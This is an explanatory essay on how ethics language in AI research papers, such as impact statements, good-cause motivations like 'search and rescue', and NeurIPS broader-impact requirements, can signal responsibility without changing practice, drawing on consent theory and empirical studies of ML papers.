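# Moral magic: how ethics language in AI papers can signal responsibility without changing practice

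## What do "moral magic" and "ethics-washing" mean?

Papers on artificial intelligence often include remarks about ethics, such as that the work will help patients, that its dangers have been considered, or that the authors favour responsible use. Some of these remarks describe what the authors did, while others are a substitute for doing it. Ethics-washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to gain credit or avoid constraint without a matching change in conduct. In the philosophy of consent, moral magic means people's power to change what others may do, or what they themselves owe, by consenting or promising. Applied to an AI paper, it means the false impression that the words of an ethics statement can change what is permitted or owed in the same way.

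Many such remarks appear in an impact statement, a passage on the possible social consequences of the work, which some conferences have required. Imagine a paper that presents a model for inferring a caller's mood from recordings of phone calls. Its impact statement (an invention, like the paper) runs:

> Our method could improve access to mental-health care worldwide. Like any powerful technology, it could also be misused. We take these concerns seriously and are committed to the responsible development of voice analysis. We encourage practitioners to consider the ethical implications before deployment.

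All four sentences may be true and sincere, but a team that had hardly thought about the matter could have written them too. They also rule out almost nothing that either team might do with the model. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, parodies this kind of writing with a mock statement whose authors call their subject "really important, on so many levels" and then regret that they have run out of space.

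### Consent and promises

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) started from the odd fact that people can change one another's rights and duties merely by deciding to. Someone who makes a promise creates a duty for herself, and someone who consents gives another person a new right. Hurd wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party", a line that Kenneth Simons calls "widely quoted" in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. The guest comes through the same door as the trespasser and may sit in the same chair, but the host has agreed to the guest being there.

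Hurd derives this power from autonomy. Being a self-governing person means, in part, being able to create and dissolve such rights, so the power belongs to the person who holds them. Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses an example to show how narrow this power is. A man late for a flight asks to borrow your car, and you agree. Your consent releases him from a duty he owed you, but taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and your family has to do without it for days. Consent lifts only duties owed to the person who gives it, and not even all of those. Hurd had allowed for something similar in passages that *Magic* (2019), a law blog post, reprints at length. She separates consent that makes a wrong act right from consent that yields a "stained permission", where nobody still has a right against the act but it remains in some sense wrong.

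Renzo reports Tom Dougherty's observation that consent turns a duty into a permission, and a promise does the reverse.

Philosophers still disagree about what a person must do to consent. Larry Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agreed with Hurd that consent is a state of mind, but argued that the consenter intends only to give up her objection to the other person's act, not the act itself. Others hold that she must also communicate her decision, or at least try to, so her words help to complete the waiver of a right instead of just being evidence of it. On either view, words have no force if the speaker never held the right.

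Consent can be invalid even when the right person gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as "sufficiently capacitated, informed, and voluntary". Hurd holds that consent has no moral force when it results from youth, insanity or duress. A. John Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds a limit on what people can consent to, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. For personal data, Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent in Online Social Networks*, require that consent authorise a specific course of action.

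A promise requires someone to whom the promiser owes the act, and it must be definite enough for that person to tell whether the promiser kept it. Renzo notes that many philosophers think the recipient must also accept the promise.

### Testing the invented statement

The people with the most at stake in the mood model are the callers whose voices trained it and the callers on whom an employer or insurer may later use it. If scoring their moods wrongs them, only they can waive the complaint. The authors' statement that they take "these concerns seriously" describes their own attitude and does not release anyone from an obligation to the callers.

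Suppose instead that the callers had heard a notice that the company records its calls, and had stayed on the line. That would at least be their own consent, but Lovato and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would cover enough. They argue that most users of online platforms know little about what they are agreeing to in the terms of service, have no power to negotiate, click through out of fatigue, and accept language so broad that it covers uses they could not have considered. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) applies this last point to generative AI, where someone may agree to an initial use of her data and the system's outputs may go far beyond that permission. Similarly, callers who agree to be recorded have not thereby agreed to have their moods scored. Each call also includes a second speaker, and Lovato and colleagues' central worry is that one person's consent exposes other people's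 data. But whether the callers' consent was good or bad, any moral permission would come from that consent, and the authors' four sentences would add nothing to it.

The sentence could be read as a promise, since the team writes that they "are committed", but it doesn't specify to whom. The quickest way to check whether a promise has content is to try to describe a breach. If the team sold the model to a debt collector, it could call the sale responsible development with suitable safeguards, and nobody could use the sentence to show that it had broken its word. By contrast, "We will delete any caller's recording within thirty days of a request to this address" makes a promise to callers, and on the thirty-first day a caller can ask whether the recording is gone.

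It makes little difference which theory of promising one prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises distinguishes the view that promisers bind themselves directly, by a power of their own, from views that base the duty on a convention, on the expectations a promise raises, or on a joint commitment. The invented authors probably fare best under the expectation view, because a reader might well come to expect something of them, though she would struggle to say what.

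The statement ends by leaving the problem to "practitioners". Authors can ask strangers to think about ethics, but they have no authority over them unless something else, such as a licence, grants it.

A fair objection is that authors write impact statements to inform, not to give consent or make promises. If they report that the model misjudges callers with strong accents, or describe a misuse that outsiders would not have foreseen, they have done something useful even though no one's duties have changed. That seems right, and it limits the charge. The term "moral magic" fits only when someone treats the statement as having settled a moral question. For example, a reviewer might read that the authors take concerns seriously and ask nothing more, or authors might feel that the matter is closed because they have written a paragraph about it. The invented statement is easy to treat this way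 mainly because it contains so little information to respond to.

The phrase "moral magic" comes from the philosophy of consent, and applying it to ethics passages in AI papers extends it by analogy. Writers on computing had already used it in nearly its original sense, to refer to actual consent. Lovato and colleagues applied it to personal data in 2020, and *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) used it in discussing when the actions of an autonomous party, including an AI agent, are legitimate. Two other works come closer to the extended sense but don't use Hurd's phrase. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Daniela Tafani blames those narratives partly on "magical thinking" about what machine-learning systems can do. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, the computer scientists Jackson and Scott (2026) object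 to robotics papers in which the words "search and rescue" serve as an "incantation to deflect moral criticism".

### From whitewash to ethics-washing

"Ethics-washing" has older roots than "moral magic". By the seventeenth century, "whitewashing" had come to mean concealing what was bad about something, as well as painting walls. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) recounts that the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels does save water, but the hotels kept quiet about the money they saved on laundry.

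In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Edward Harcourt (2026) describes ethics-washing as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then disposing of it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British stamp of product quality). He compares the result to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

The term "ethics-washing" came into use about AI in 2018. Ben Wagner (2018) used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and in his first note he credited it to Chris Marsden, who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May that year. Wagner's complaint was more about policy than publicity. He argued that governments that could not or would not regulate technology saw ethics as an "easy" option, and that companies used it as a new name for regulating themselves.

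Wagner's main example was the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already contains rights that could be enforced. Wagner argued that restating them as ethical guidance makes them merely "potential" rights and leaves a person who suffers a violation with no court to go to. This is a more serious failure than that of the invented impact statement. The mood paper only seems to create a duty, while on Wagner's account the Commission was presenting existing duties as optional.

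The guidelines came out in April 2019 and were immediately criticized by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote them. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them the best in the world on the subject but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He wrote that, in talk of trustworthy AI, ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that by ethics washing he meant companies taking part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his warning that technology firms were also paying for ethics research at universities to create an illusion of action.

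Related terms followed, including "machinewashing" and "ethics theater". Fairwashing and safetywashing are narrower. Fairwashing means giving a false impression that a model respects a value such as fairness, and safetywashing means presenting general capability gains, or ordinary work, as progress in safety.

### Intent or results

Metzinger's meaning depends on the companies' motive, which is to cause delay by debating ethics. Seele and Schultz likewise treat machinewashing as a deliberate strategy to mislead. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by the philosopher Lisa Herzog and four co-authors, similarly describes invoking ethical principles "without any real intention of taking them seriously".

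Other definitions leave motive out. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the label where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", which can happen even when the people at a company are sincere. The older literature on greenwashing is divided in the same way. Among the definitions Seele and Schultz collected, the Oxford English Dictionary's covers an image that people perceive as "unfounded or intentionally misleading", so intent is not required. Another, from a study of Chinese energy companies, requires only poor environmental performance and positive communication about it.

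Herzog and colleagues use both kinds of definition in one essay, and admit that the term is still ill-defined from an institutional point of view. Their example shows why it is awkward to include motive in the definition. Adam, a doctoral student loosely modelled on published research, joins a project to advise on responsible AI in government. The team has told him that it will put his recommendations into practice, but his colleagues argue with them, set them aside or ignore them. The project goes ahead exactly as it would have without him. Adam is sincere, and his colleagues may be too, but they may have deadlines to meet. Under a definition based on intent, the term would apply only if someone had acted in bad faith.

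The case for keeping intent in the definition is that "washing" sounds like an accusation, and it seems unfair to use one word for a liar and for a tired author with a form to fill in. That is a real cost. But outsiders can seldom observe intent, whereas they can often find out what a team or a company did. Wagner's own test for serious ethical frameworks needs no mind-reading either. He asks whether they provide for:

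- early and regular participation by outsiders;
- independent external oversight;
- open procedures for decisions;
- a stable and justified list of standards;
- no substitution of ethics for rights;
- a clear account of what happens when commitments and law conflict.

From here on, "ethics-washing" means using ethics language without changing practice, whether or not anyone acted in bad faith. A team that changed its practice but still failed to prevent harm has not ethics-washed.

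The invented statement contains no promise, but on this definition its wording cannot show whether its writers ethics-washed, which depends on what they did. If they had turned down the debt collector because of the concerns it describes, the passage would be a poor report of a real practice. Dismissing it unread would come close to what Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) calls ethics bashing, or rejecting moral reasoning itself because some organisations misuse it.

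### Where ethics language appears in a paper

Ethics language appears in five places in or alongside a technical paper, and the four invented sentences could be spread across most of them.

Authors use the opening motivation to explain why the problem deserves attention. "Our method could improve access to mental-health care" would fit in the first paragraph of the introduction, where it gives a reason for doing the work and readers may not read it as an ethical claim.

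The impact statement, usually near the end of a paper, directly addresses the work's consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked for one in 2020 and then replaced the separate section with a checklist.

In a checklist, authors answer set questions for the conference, such as "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The mood paper's one sentence saying that the method "could also be misused" is enough for a truthful yes, because the question only covers whether impacts were discussed. Jackson and Scott quote fuller guidance from the NeurIPS checklist, under which authors should consider harms from correct use, from wrong results and from misuse. An author who followed that guidance would have to write something about callers.

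The limitations section describes where the method fails or the evidence is insufficient. Most of it is technical, but a technical limit can matter morally. If the team had tested the model only on calls in English, a hospital in Lisbon would learn more from that fact than from any declaration of responsibility.

Released models often come with documentation in the form of a "model card", a short document listing intended uses, test results and known risks. People who may deploy the model read it, so "we encourage practitioners to consider the ethical implications" would at least reach practitioners there. "Not intended for use in hiring" would be more definite, but it would still describe only the developers' intention. An employer who ignored it would break no agreement unless the licence contained the same restriction.

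## How do AI papers use good causes to justify technical work?

Some conferences require an impact statement, but authors who open a paper by saying that their method will help sick people or find missing ones do so voluntarily, usually in a sentence or two before turning to the technical problem. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) measured how often authors make such claims and how well they support them. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

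The team traced what it calls the justificatory chain in every paper, the reasons that lead from a broad goal to the particular project. It found that 68% of the papers named no societal need, 17% named one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% argued the connection rigorously. The grading was generous, since a passage earned the top mark if it had as much detail as authors normally give to technical implications, whether or not the readers found it convincing. Pairs of readers graded 40% of the papers and reached substantial agreement.

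Of the 100 papers, 98 mentioned no possible harm, one mentioned harm in passing and one discussed it. Some of those 98 were about identifying people in images or swapping faces in pictures. Of all 100 papers, 96% cited performance as a merit of the work, and none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The most influential papers were much more likely to name no social need than to name one and support it badly. A paper that proves a bound on a learning algorithm and claims no social benefit isn't using a good cause to justify its work. The complaint about empty justifications applies to the 17% that named a need but supported it badly, which is slightly more than half of the papers that named one. Birhane and colleagues add that papers that mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely returned to them.

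The team chose the papers for their influence, so the percentages don't describe machine learning as a whole. The papers also all predate 2020, when NeurIPS first asked for impact statements.

### Later counts

Later studies replaced close reading with analysis of many more papers. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) set out to extend the work of Birhane and colleagues to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They used word lists to detect ten values, including performance, novelty, fairness and societal implications. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision still stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Across the AI fields, seven of the ten values appeared more often over time.

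This supports the older finding about technical values, but is weaker evidence about social ones. Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, and found that these missed subtly expressed values and skewed the totals towards obvious ones. Searching abstracts would also miss any good causes that papers mention only in the introduction.

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences and ran it on 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, including their introductions and conclusions. Only 12% of the papers had a main research question about a societal matter. The amount of societal language rose and fell without a clear trend, but the share of societal sentences written by teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers grew from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024.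 The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26% to 4%.

This could mean that people with no training in social questions increasingly decorate their papers with them. Markus and colleagues offer kinder explanations. Norms in computer science may have changed, the field may have moved from basic methods to applications, or people who do computational social science may count as computer scientists because of where they have published. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because the classifier flags a sentence about hate speech whether the paper studies hate speech or mentions it only once.

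*Beyond Good Intentions* (2023) gives a similar figure for language technology. About 13% of the 76,000 papers in the field's main archive relate to social good, and the share has risen in recent years. The 12% and 13% figures count papers by topic, whereas Birhane and colleagues counted any mention of a need. Their count could therefore include an optimisation paper that mentions cancer only in passing, as well as a cancer screening paper that justifies its work very well.

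### Search and rescue

Jackson and Scott named one use of good causes "sidepromising", in which academics develop harmful technologies while emphasizing hypothetical future benefits and playing down the harms. Their main example is "search and rescue". They found that phrase in 20 years of proceedings, in 155 papers from ICRA, a large robotics conference, and about 192 from HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction.

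The counts prove little by themselves. Jackson and Scott acknowledge that some of the papers mention search and rescue only in passing, and a phrase count cannot show what motivated the research. They don't say how many papers the conferences published in total. They also used two publishers' search engines, so the higher number for HRI may not mean that the phrase is more common there.

They ask whether rescue is plausibly among the most likely uses of the work and the ones most worth discussing. They set aside whether authors sincerely have rescue in mind, which they call impossible to settle. Some robots easily meet this standard. The Robocue, for instance, has a conveyor belt that draws an injured person into its body and carries them away.

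Jackson and Scott class other work as "implausible" because it has no evident use in a rescue. A robot needs some advantage over a dog, a human expert or a drone. They see none in the Loper, a robot that rolls up stairs, which was presented in a paper called "A Search and Rescue Robot". Researchers have even cited search and rescue as a motive for making robots express emotions through colour, sound and vibration. These are Jackson and Scott's own judgments, and they don't report asking any rescue workers. A firefighter might see a use for a stair-climbing robot in a building too dangerous to enter.

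The "dual-use" projects are more serious. They could help rescuers, but Jackson and Scott think people are more likely to use them for something else. Much of the research deals only with finding people, not rescuing them, and software that finds a person in a drone's camera feed works the same way whatever the operator intends. One published set of training images, the Search and Rescue Image Dataset for Person Detection, includes people who look injured or exhausted, but also people running or apparently hiding under cars.

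Jackson and Scott acknowledge that someone might run to fetch help for a friend, or that a flood might leave a person beneath a car. A frightened child might even hide from a search party. But people also run and hide because they fear what the drone will do to them, and a detector trained on these pictures should get better at finding such people. This second use is obvious enough that a reader could reasonably expect the images' creators to discuss it, although the images don't show what the creators intended.

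The promised benefit is real but small so far. According to Jackson and Scott, drones have taken part in a few hundred search-and-rescue operations worldwide, and the first reported rescue in which software spotted the missing person came in Poland in 2021. They find that the total number of people rescued, as reported by a drone manufacturer, roughly equals the number killed by drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010 alone. This comparison is weak evidence of how a person detector for small drones will be used, because the strikes came from large military aircraft controlled by human pilots.

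Jackson and Scott argue that roboticists describe their work this way because they need the approval of two groups who want different things. Peer reviewers value scientific and social progress, while funding often comes from the military or the healthcare industry. A rescue robot suits both, because a military agency can fund it and a civilian academic can approve of it. Proposals also describe work that nobody has done yet, which makes it easy to overstate the benefits. Funders may be franker than researchers. Jackson and Scott note that DARPA, the US military's research agency, is open about wanting rescue technology for other purposes.

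This account of the incentives is sensible, but it remains a hypothesis because they do not match the papers they counted to funders. They think many researchers have persuaded themselves, and do not accuse them of lying. They call the position of someone caught between funding, publication and conscience "unenviable".

The paper is openly partisan, and Jackson and Scott label it work in progress. They describe American society as more interested in surveillance and violence than in rescue, and hope that "broadly antiracist, antifascist, and anticapitalist efforts" will reduce sidepromising. Their definition of the term also assumes that the technology is harmful. Many readers would dispute that in the case of Ukraine's military drones, which Jackson and Scott use to illustrate how drones have changed war. But someone who thinks a military use is justified can still object when a paper with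 an obvious military use mentions only rescue.

In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), researchers at a robotics institute, examined 919 robotics papers that use this stock phrase for the jobs robots should take over. Only 25 of the papers (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most commonly pilot, soldier or farmer. An engineer's guess about which jobs are dangerous may be a poor one, since the labour research they review suggests that official records can miss up to 70% of workplace injuries. They also stress that workers' own views matter in deciding whether a job is dull or dirty. They would keep the phrase as a starting point for asking about a job.

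### From a benchmark score to a social benefit

Even when a good cause is plausible, a paper's experiments may have little to do with it. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) uses "social claims" to mean statements about a method's social benefits or real-world abilities. This category is broader than the societal needs that Birhane and colleagues looked for. It includes, for example, the statement that face recognition is "closely approaching human-level performance". That breadth may explain why Kou's earlier paper, *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), could call social claims "commonplace" while relying on a survey in which most papers named no societal need.

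A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with an agreed way of scoring answers. A high score shows that a model gives the expected answers on those examples. Take the invented mood paper's claim that its method "could improve access to mental-health care worldwide". For that to come true:

1. the model must read moods correctly in calls unlike those in its test set;
2. someone at a clinic must see the result and act on it;
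3. the clinic must have an appointment to offer;
4. the caller must be someone who would otherwise have gone without care.

The benchmark gives some evidence for step 1 but none for the later steps. A better score wouldn't change that, because those steps depend on clinics and callers.

Average accuracy can also hide how much a single mistake matters to the person it affects. On a test set of a million faces, a thousand extra mistakes lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Kou and colleagues point to Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. They don't show that the police had relied on any paper's claims, and they leave tracing such links to future work.

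*The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examines the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. In 82 of them, the stated motive was to fight misinformation, but 56% of the papers were vague about how the work would do so. For example, an introduction might describe software that identifies false claims without explaining what would happen next, such as whether a platform would delete the claims, attach warnings or pass them to a journalist. The vague accounts almost never mentioned who would use the output, whereas about half of the clear ones did.

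Papers with a clear story also had problems. Of those that hoped to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on sorting claims into categories such as true and false, and only 31% included any search for evidence, which is most of a fact-checker's work. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who work on automated fact-checking themselves, argue that vagueness encourages overclaiming and protects a paper from criticism. If a paper doesn't name its intended users, it is hard to object that the tool won't work for journalists.

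Claims like these can also gain authority through citation. Kou and colleagues describe how researchers cite the social claims of earlier papers, often by senior figures, and gain standing and funding from them even if the benefits never arrived. A reader who follows such a citation may reach another paper's introduction, whereas a citation for a benchmark result should lead to an experiment. Kou and colleagues don't trace a particular claim this way, but the survey by Nakajima and colleagues offers related evidence. It found 194 papers that cited a source when they called work dull, dirty or dangerous, but only 15 of those citations led to a formal definition of any of the words.

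Kou and colleagues also describe three beliefs that protect social claims from challenge. One is that justifying these claims isn't a machine-learning researcher's job, and that experienced readers know to ignore them. They reply that many readers are not experienced, and that researchers can defend what they choose to assert without becoming social scientists. This seems right, since an author who finds a claim too hard to justify can make a smaller one.

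Kou and colleagues also reject the belief that authors should just delete the claims. They argue that funders, reviewers and the public would infer them anyway, in a field that rewards usefulness. This argument is less convincing. Readers who infer a claim can't cite the paper for it, so deletion would at least interrupt the trail of citations that Kou and colleagues complain about.

The remaining belief is that no one can trace how a sentence in a paper leads to harm, so the people who deploy the technology should be the ones to worry about it. Kou and colleagues call this pessimism "intellectual laziness", which is a bit harsh because they haven't traced such a path either. But a claim still needs support even if no one can trace its harms. A reviewer can ask for evidence that a model helps patients without first proving that the claim hurt someone.

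### Undefined moral words

Even papers about morality often use moral terms loosely. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology, including papers about software that detects moral values in text or gives ethical advice. They found that 61 (66%) did not define the moral terms they used. Some used "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably, and others treated "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. Two outside annotators checked a sample of 25 papers and largely agreed with the survey's readings.

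A paper that predicts which of five labels a person gave to a tweet may need no definition beyond those labels. The problem arises when the meaning shifts partway through a paper. Vida and colleagues list 11 papers whose authors said they were describing what people believe, or working in applied ethics, but whose models then produced moral judgements about new situations. A survey can establish that most respondents disapprove of a white lie, but it doesn't justify a program's verdict that the lie is wrong.

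The survey covers papers about morality, not papers that merely appeal to it in an opening paragraph, so it provides no direct evidence of why authors mention good causes. But it does make it less likely that an author who writes "for social good" in passing has a definite good in mind.

### Uncertain uses and reasonable hopes

Authors who mention good causes have a good defence. Nobody developing a faster way to train a network can know what people will train with it, and few readers would mistake an introduction for a forecast. Wanting to help patients is a respectable reason to do the work, and the hope of helping them may be sincere and reasonable even if the work never does. Demanding proof of benefit in advance would also push researchers towards projects with predictable results.

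NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research "not tied to particular applications", but it asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reproduces this guidance from the NeurIPS checklist.

Critics sometimes ask too much of papers that cite good causes. Jackson and Scott object to papers that present better climate models as help with climate change, arguing that even a perfect model "would do nothing by itself" to improve matters. That is true of almost any knowledge, and a forecast can still be valuable to people who act on it. Their other complaint, that many of these papers leave out the emissions from their own computing, is fairer.

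Kou and colleagues answer the worry about free inquiry with a case from the 1980s. AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used uniform groups of patients, and their pressure helped produce a more practical kind of trial alongside the traditional one. The case shows that outside demands can improve science, though one success doesn't show that such demands have no drawbacks. Kou and colleagues also doubt that basic research is as free of practical aims as it sounds. They cite an analysis of US Department of Defense calls for proposals, which found that the label "basic research" often obscures military aims.

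Uncertainty about how a method will be used applies to its benefits as much as to its harms. Authors who can't predict who will use a method have no better grounds for saying it will help patients than for saying it will help stalkers. If this uncertainty excuses them from discussing misuse, it should also make them modest about the good they promise. Yet of the 100 papers Birhane and colleagues examined, 32 named a social need and only two mentioned a possible harm.

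Uncertainty can also excuse every paper in a series. In Jackson and Scott's example, the original paper on generative adversarial networks, an early method for producing realistic pictures, did not mention social effects, and neither did a 2020 follow-up. A 2022 paper that introduced the method behind many later image generators did raise the abuse of women through faked images, but said it was "not clear" how much the method added to the problem. Jackson and Scott see a pattern in which early researchers fail to foresee the harm and later ones regard their own contribution as minor. Each paper's position may be defensible, and one can hardly blame the first researchers for not predicting everything that followed, but nobody ever had to take the problem on.

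Authors can present technical work without appealing to a good cause. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that 8% of the fact-checking papers presented the work as scientific curiosity, with no intended use for the software. Authors who mention a good cause can present it as a hope and say what it depends on. How much more they should say about applications depends mainly on how close the work is to use. Researchers who prove a convergence theorem can honestly say that its applications are unknown, but those who create a set of drone photographs already know that the pictures are used to train software to find people.

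## What happened when conferences required authors to write about ethics?

Until 2020, machine-learning papers could mention a good cause and leave out the harms. Early that year, NeurIPS announced that every submission must include a statement of its broader impact, and told authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) connects the rule with a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer review consider the harm computing research can do.

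The organisers gave little guidance. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question didn't apply to them. The organisers said on one web page that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. They also didn't fully explain what the statements were for. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, list several possible aims, such as raising awareness, identifying unethical research and encouraging researchers to take responsibility. They add that nobody can tell whether a rule is meeting its aims until the aims are clear.

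Requiring authors to write about ethics may lead them to add a section, to put something specific in it, or to change their research, and these results are easy to confuse. Counting sections is simple, but judging whether they are specific takes careful reading. Finding out whether the research changed requires knowing what the authors would have done without the requirement.

### The 2020 statements

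Almost all authors complied. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed 185 of them (10%) as opting out, for instance by writing only "Not applicable". They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would be 7% if none of the ambiguous statements were counted and 11% if all of them were.

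Authors opted out most often where the organisers had allowed it. They did so for 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, compared with 2% of applied papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Affiliation made less difference. Academic teams opted out for 11% of their papers, mixed teams for 9% and industry teams for 7%, but the industry figure is based on only eight papers.

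The average statement was 169 words long and the median was 138, about one short paragraph. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 211 in papers on social aspects. The longest, at 4,337 words, belonged to OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. In a survey of 50 researchers that *AI Ethics Statements* cites, the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

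The length of a statement is a poor measure of the care that went into it. Papers with only US affiliations had longer statements than papers with only Chinese ones (182 words versus 135), but this may just be because people write more in a language they find easy.

The team compared benefits with harms by counting synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" against 0.6 of "limitation". The team calls this a crude proxy. It misses words like "healthcare", which probably indicates a benefit, and "surveillance", which probably indicates a harm. Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym of "negative", whereas hardly any of the influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read had mentioned a possible harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that the requirement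 helped with a subject that researchers had otherwise overlooked. That seems right, since the requirement at least got people to write about harm.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also read 300 of the statements closely. They found that these ranged from very specific to very general, but didn't count how many were of each kind. One team working on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, described the benefits of its work and ended by conceding that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That concession applies to every paper in the subfield, so readers learn nothing from it about this one.

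Another team had worked with scores that use many genes to estimate a person's inherited risks. It explained that most of the underlying studies had used people of European ancestry, so the scores are "more accurate for individuals from those ancestry groups" and could widen existing gaps in health. Because the team identified the cause, the harm and who would suffer it, a hospital considering the scores could check whether its patients resemble the people in the studies.

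Authors were often careful about technical uncertainty. They warned that their guarantees depended on assumptions, or that an approximation might fail without notice. Some used uncertainty about society as a reason not to discuss consequences further, as when one team called any ethical consequences of applying its work an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". Others discussed possible consequences despite the uncertainty. One team, which developed an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers, pointed out that a worker who entered data wrongly could get a wrong recommendation, and that the algorithm could encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls. The team couldn't have known that either would happen, but a health service could prepare for both.

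Some of the statements are less specific than they sound. Although 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, a general reference to healthcare was enough to count. One paper on cleaning up noisy images warned that failures could lead to "biases" in other systems, without making clear whether this meant statistical error or discrimination. Of the 10% that mentioned timing, most only distinguished immediate effects from later ones.

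In 24% of the statements, authors named who should act to prevent harm, including practitioners, system designers, companies, policymakers, other researchers and sometimes themselves. In another 7%, they recommended action without assigning it to anyone. Asking practitioners to act isn't necessarily an evasion, since a hospital knows things about its patients that a model's developers don't, but it doesn't change the authors' own research.

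Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing the statements had changed any research, and judged that most authors had written theirs near the end of a project. Many had little choice, because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already under way. Prunkl and colleagues see the lateness as part of the rule itself. A conference receives a finished paper, whereas a university ethics board reviews a study before it begins and a funder reads a proposal before paying for the work. Even with better timing, studies of published statements would miss any team that abandoned a project after thinking about its consequences, because that team would have had no paper to submit.

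### The first ethics review

Alongside the statements, NeurIPS introduced an ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers passed it to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The programme chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, and presumably accepted the other two without conditions. In an account partly reproduced on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the chairs said they rejected the four only after a thorough assessment that also involved the technical reviewers and area chairs.

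The chairs asked some of the seven teams to rewrite their impact statements to discuss risks, and how to reduce them, more clearly. They asked others to change the submission itself, for example by removing problematic datasets. Rewriting a statement may make it more specific without changing the research, whereas removing a dataset changes the research, or at least the published part of it. This is the clearest case of such a change in the history of the 2020 rule. In their account, the chairs don't say how many papers were in each group.

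Authors had reason to meet the conditions because an area chair would look at the final version before the paper could appear. Other authors had no such reason to write a careful statement. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, and the organisers had promised not to reject any for a weak statement alone. The penalty was for an ethical problem that a reviewer noticed, so a vague statement could even have been safer than a frank one, which might draw attention to a problem. Prunkl and colleagues mention related pressures, such as employers' fear of legal trouble if their researchers describe a risk too plainly.

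The episode shows only that a handful of authors changed their papers when publication depended on it and someone checked that they had. It doesn't show whether penalizing bad statements would produce good ones, because NeurIPS never tried that. Prunkl and colleagues want conferences to consider such a penalty, perhaps by letting reviewers reject papers with unsatisfactory statements. But they want clear standards first, noting that university ethics boards have long reached different verdicts on the same study.

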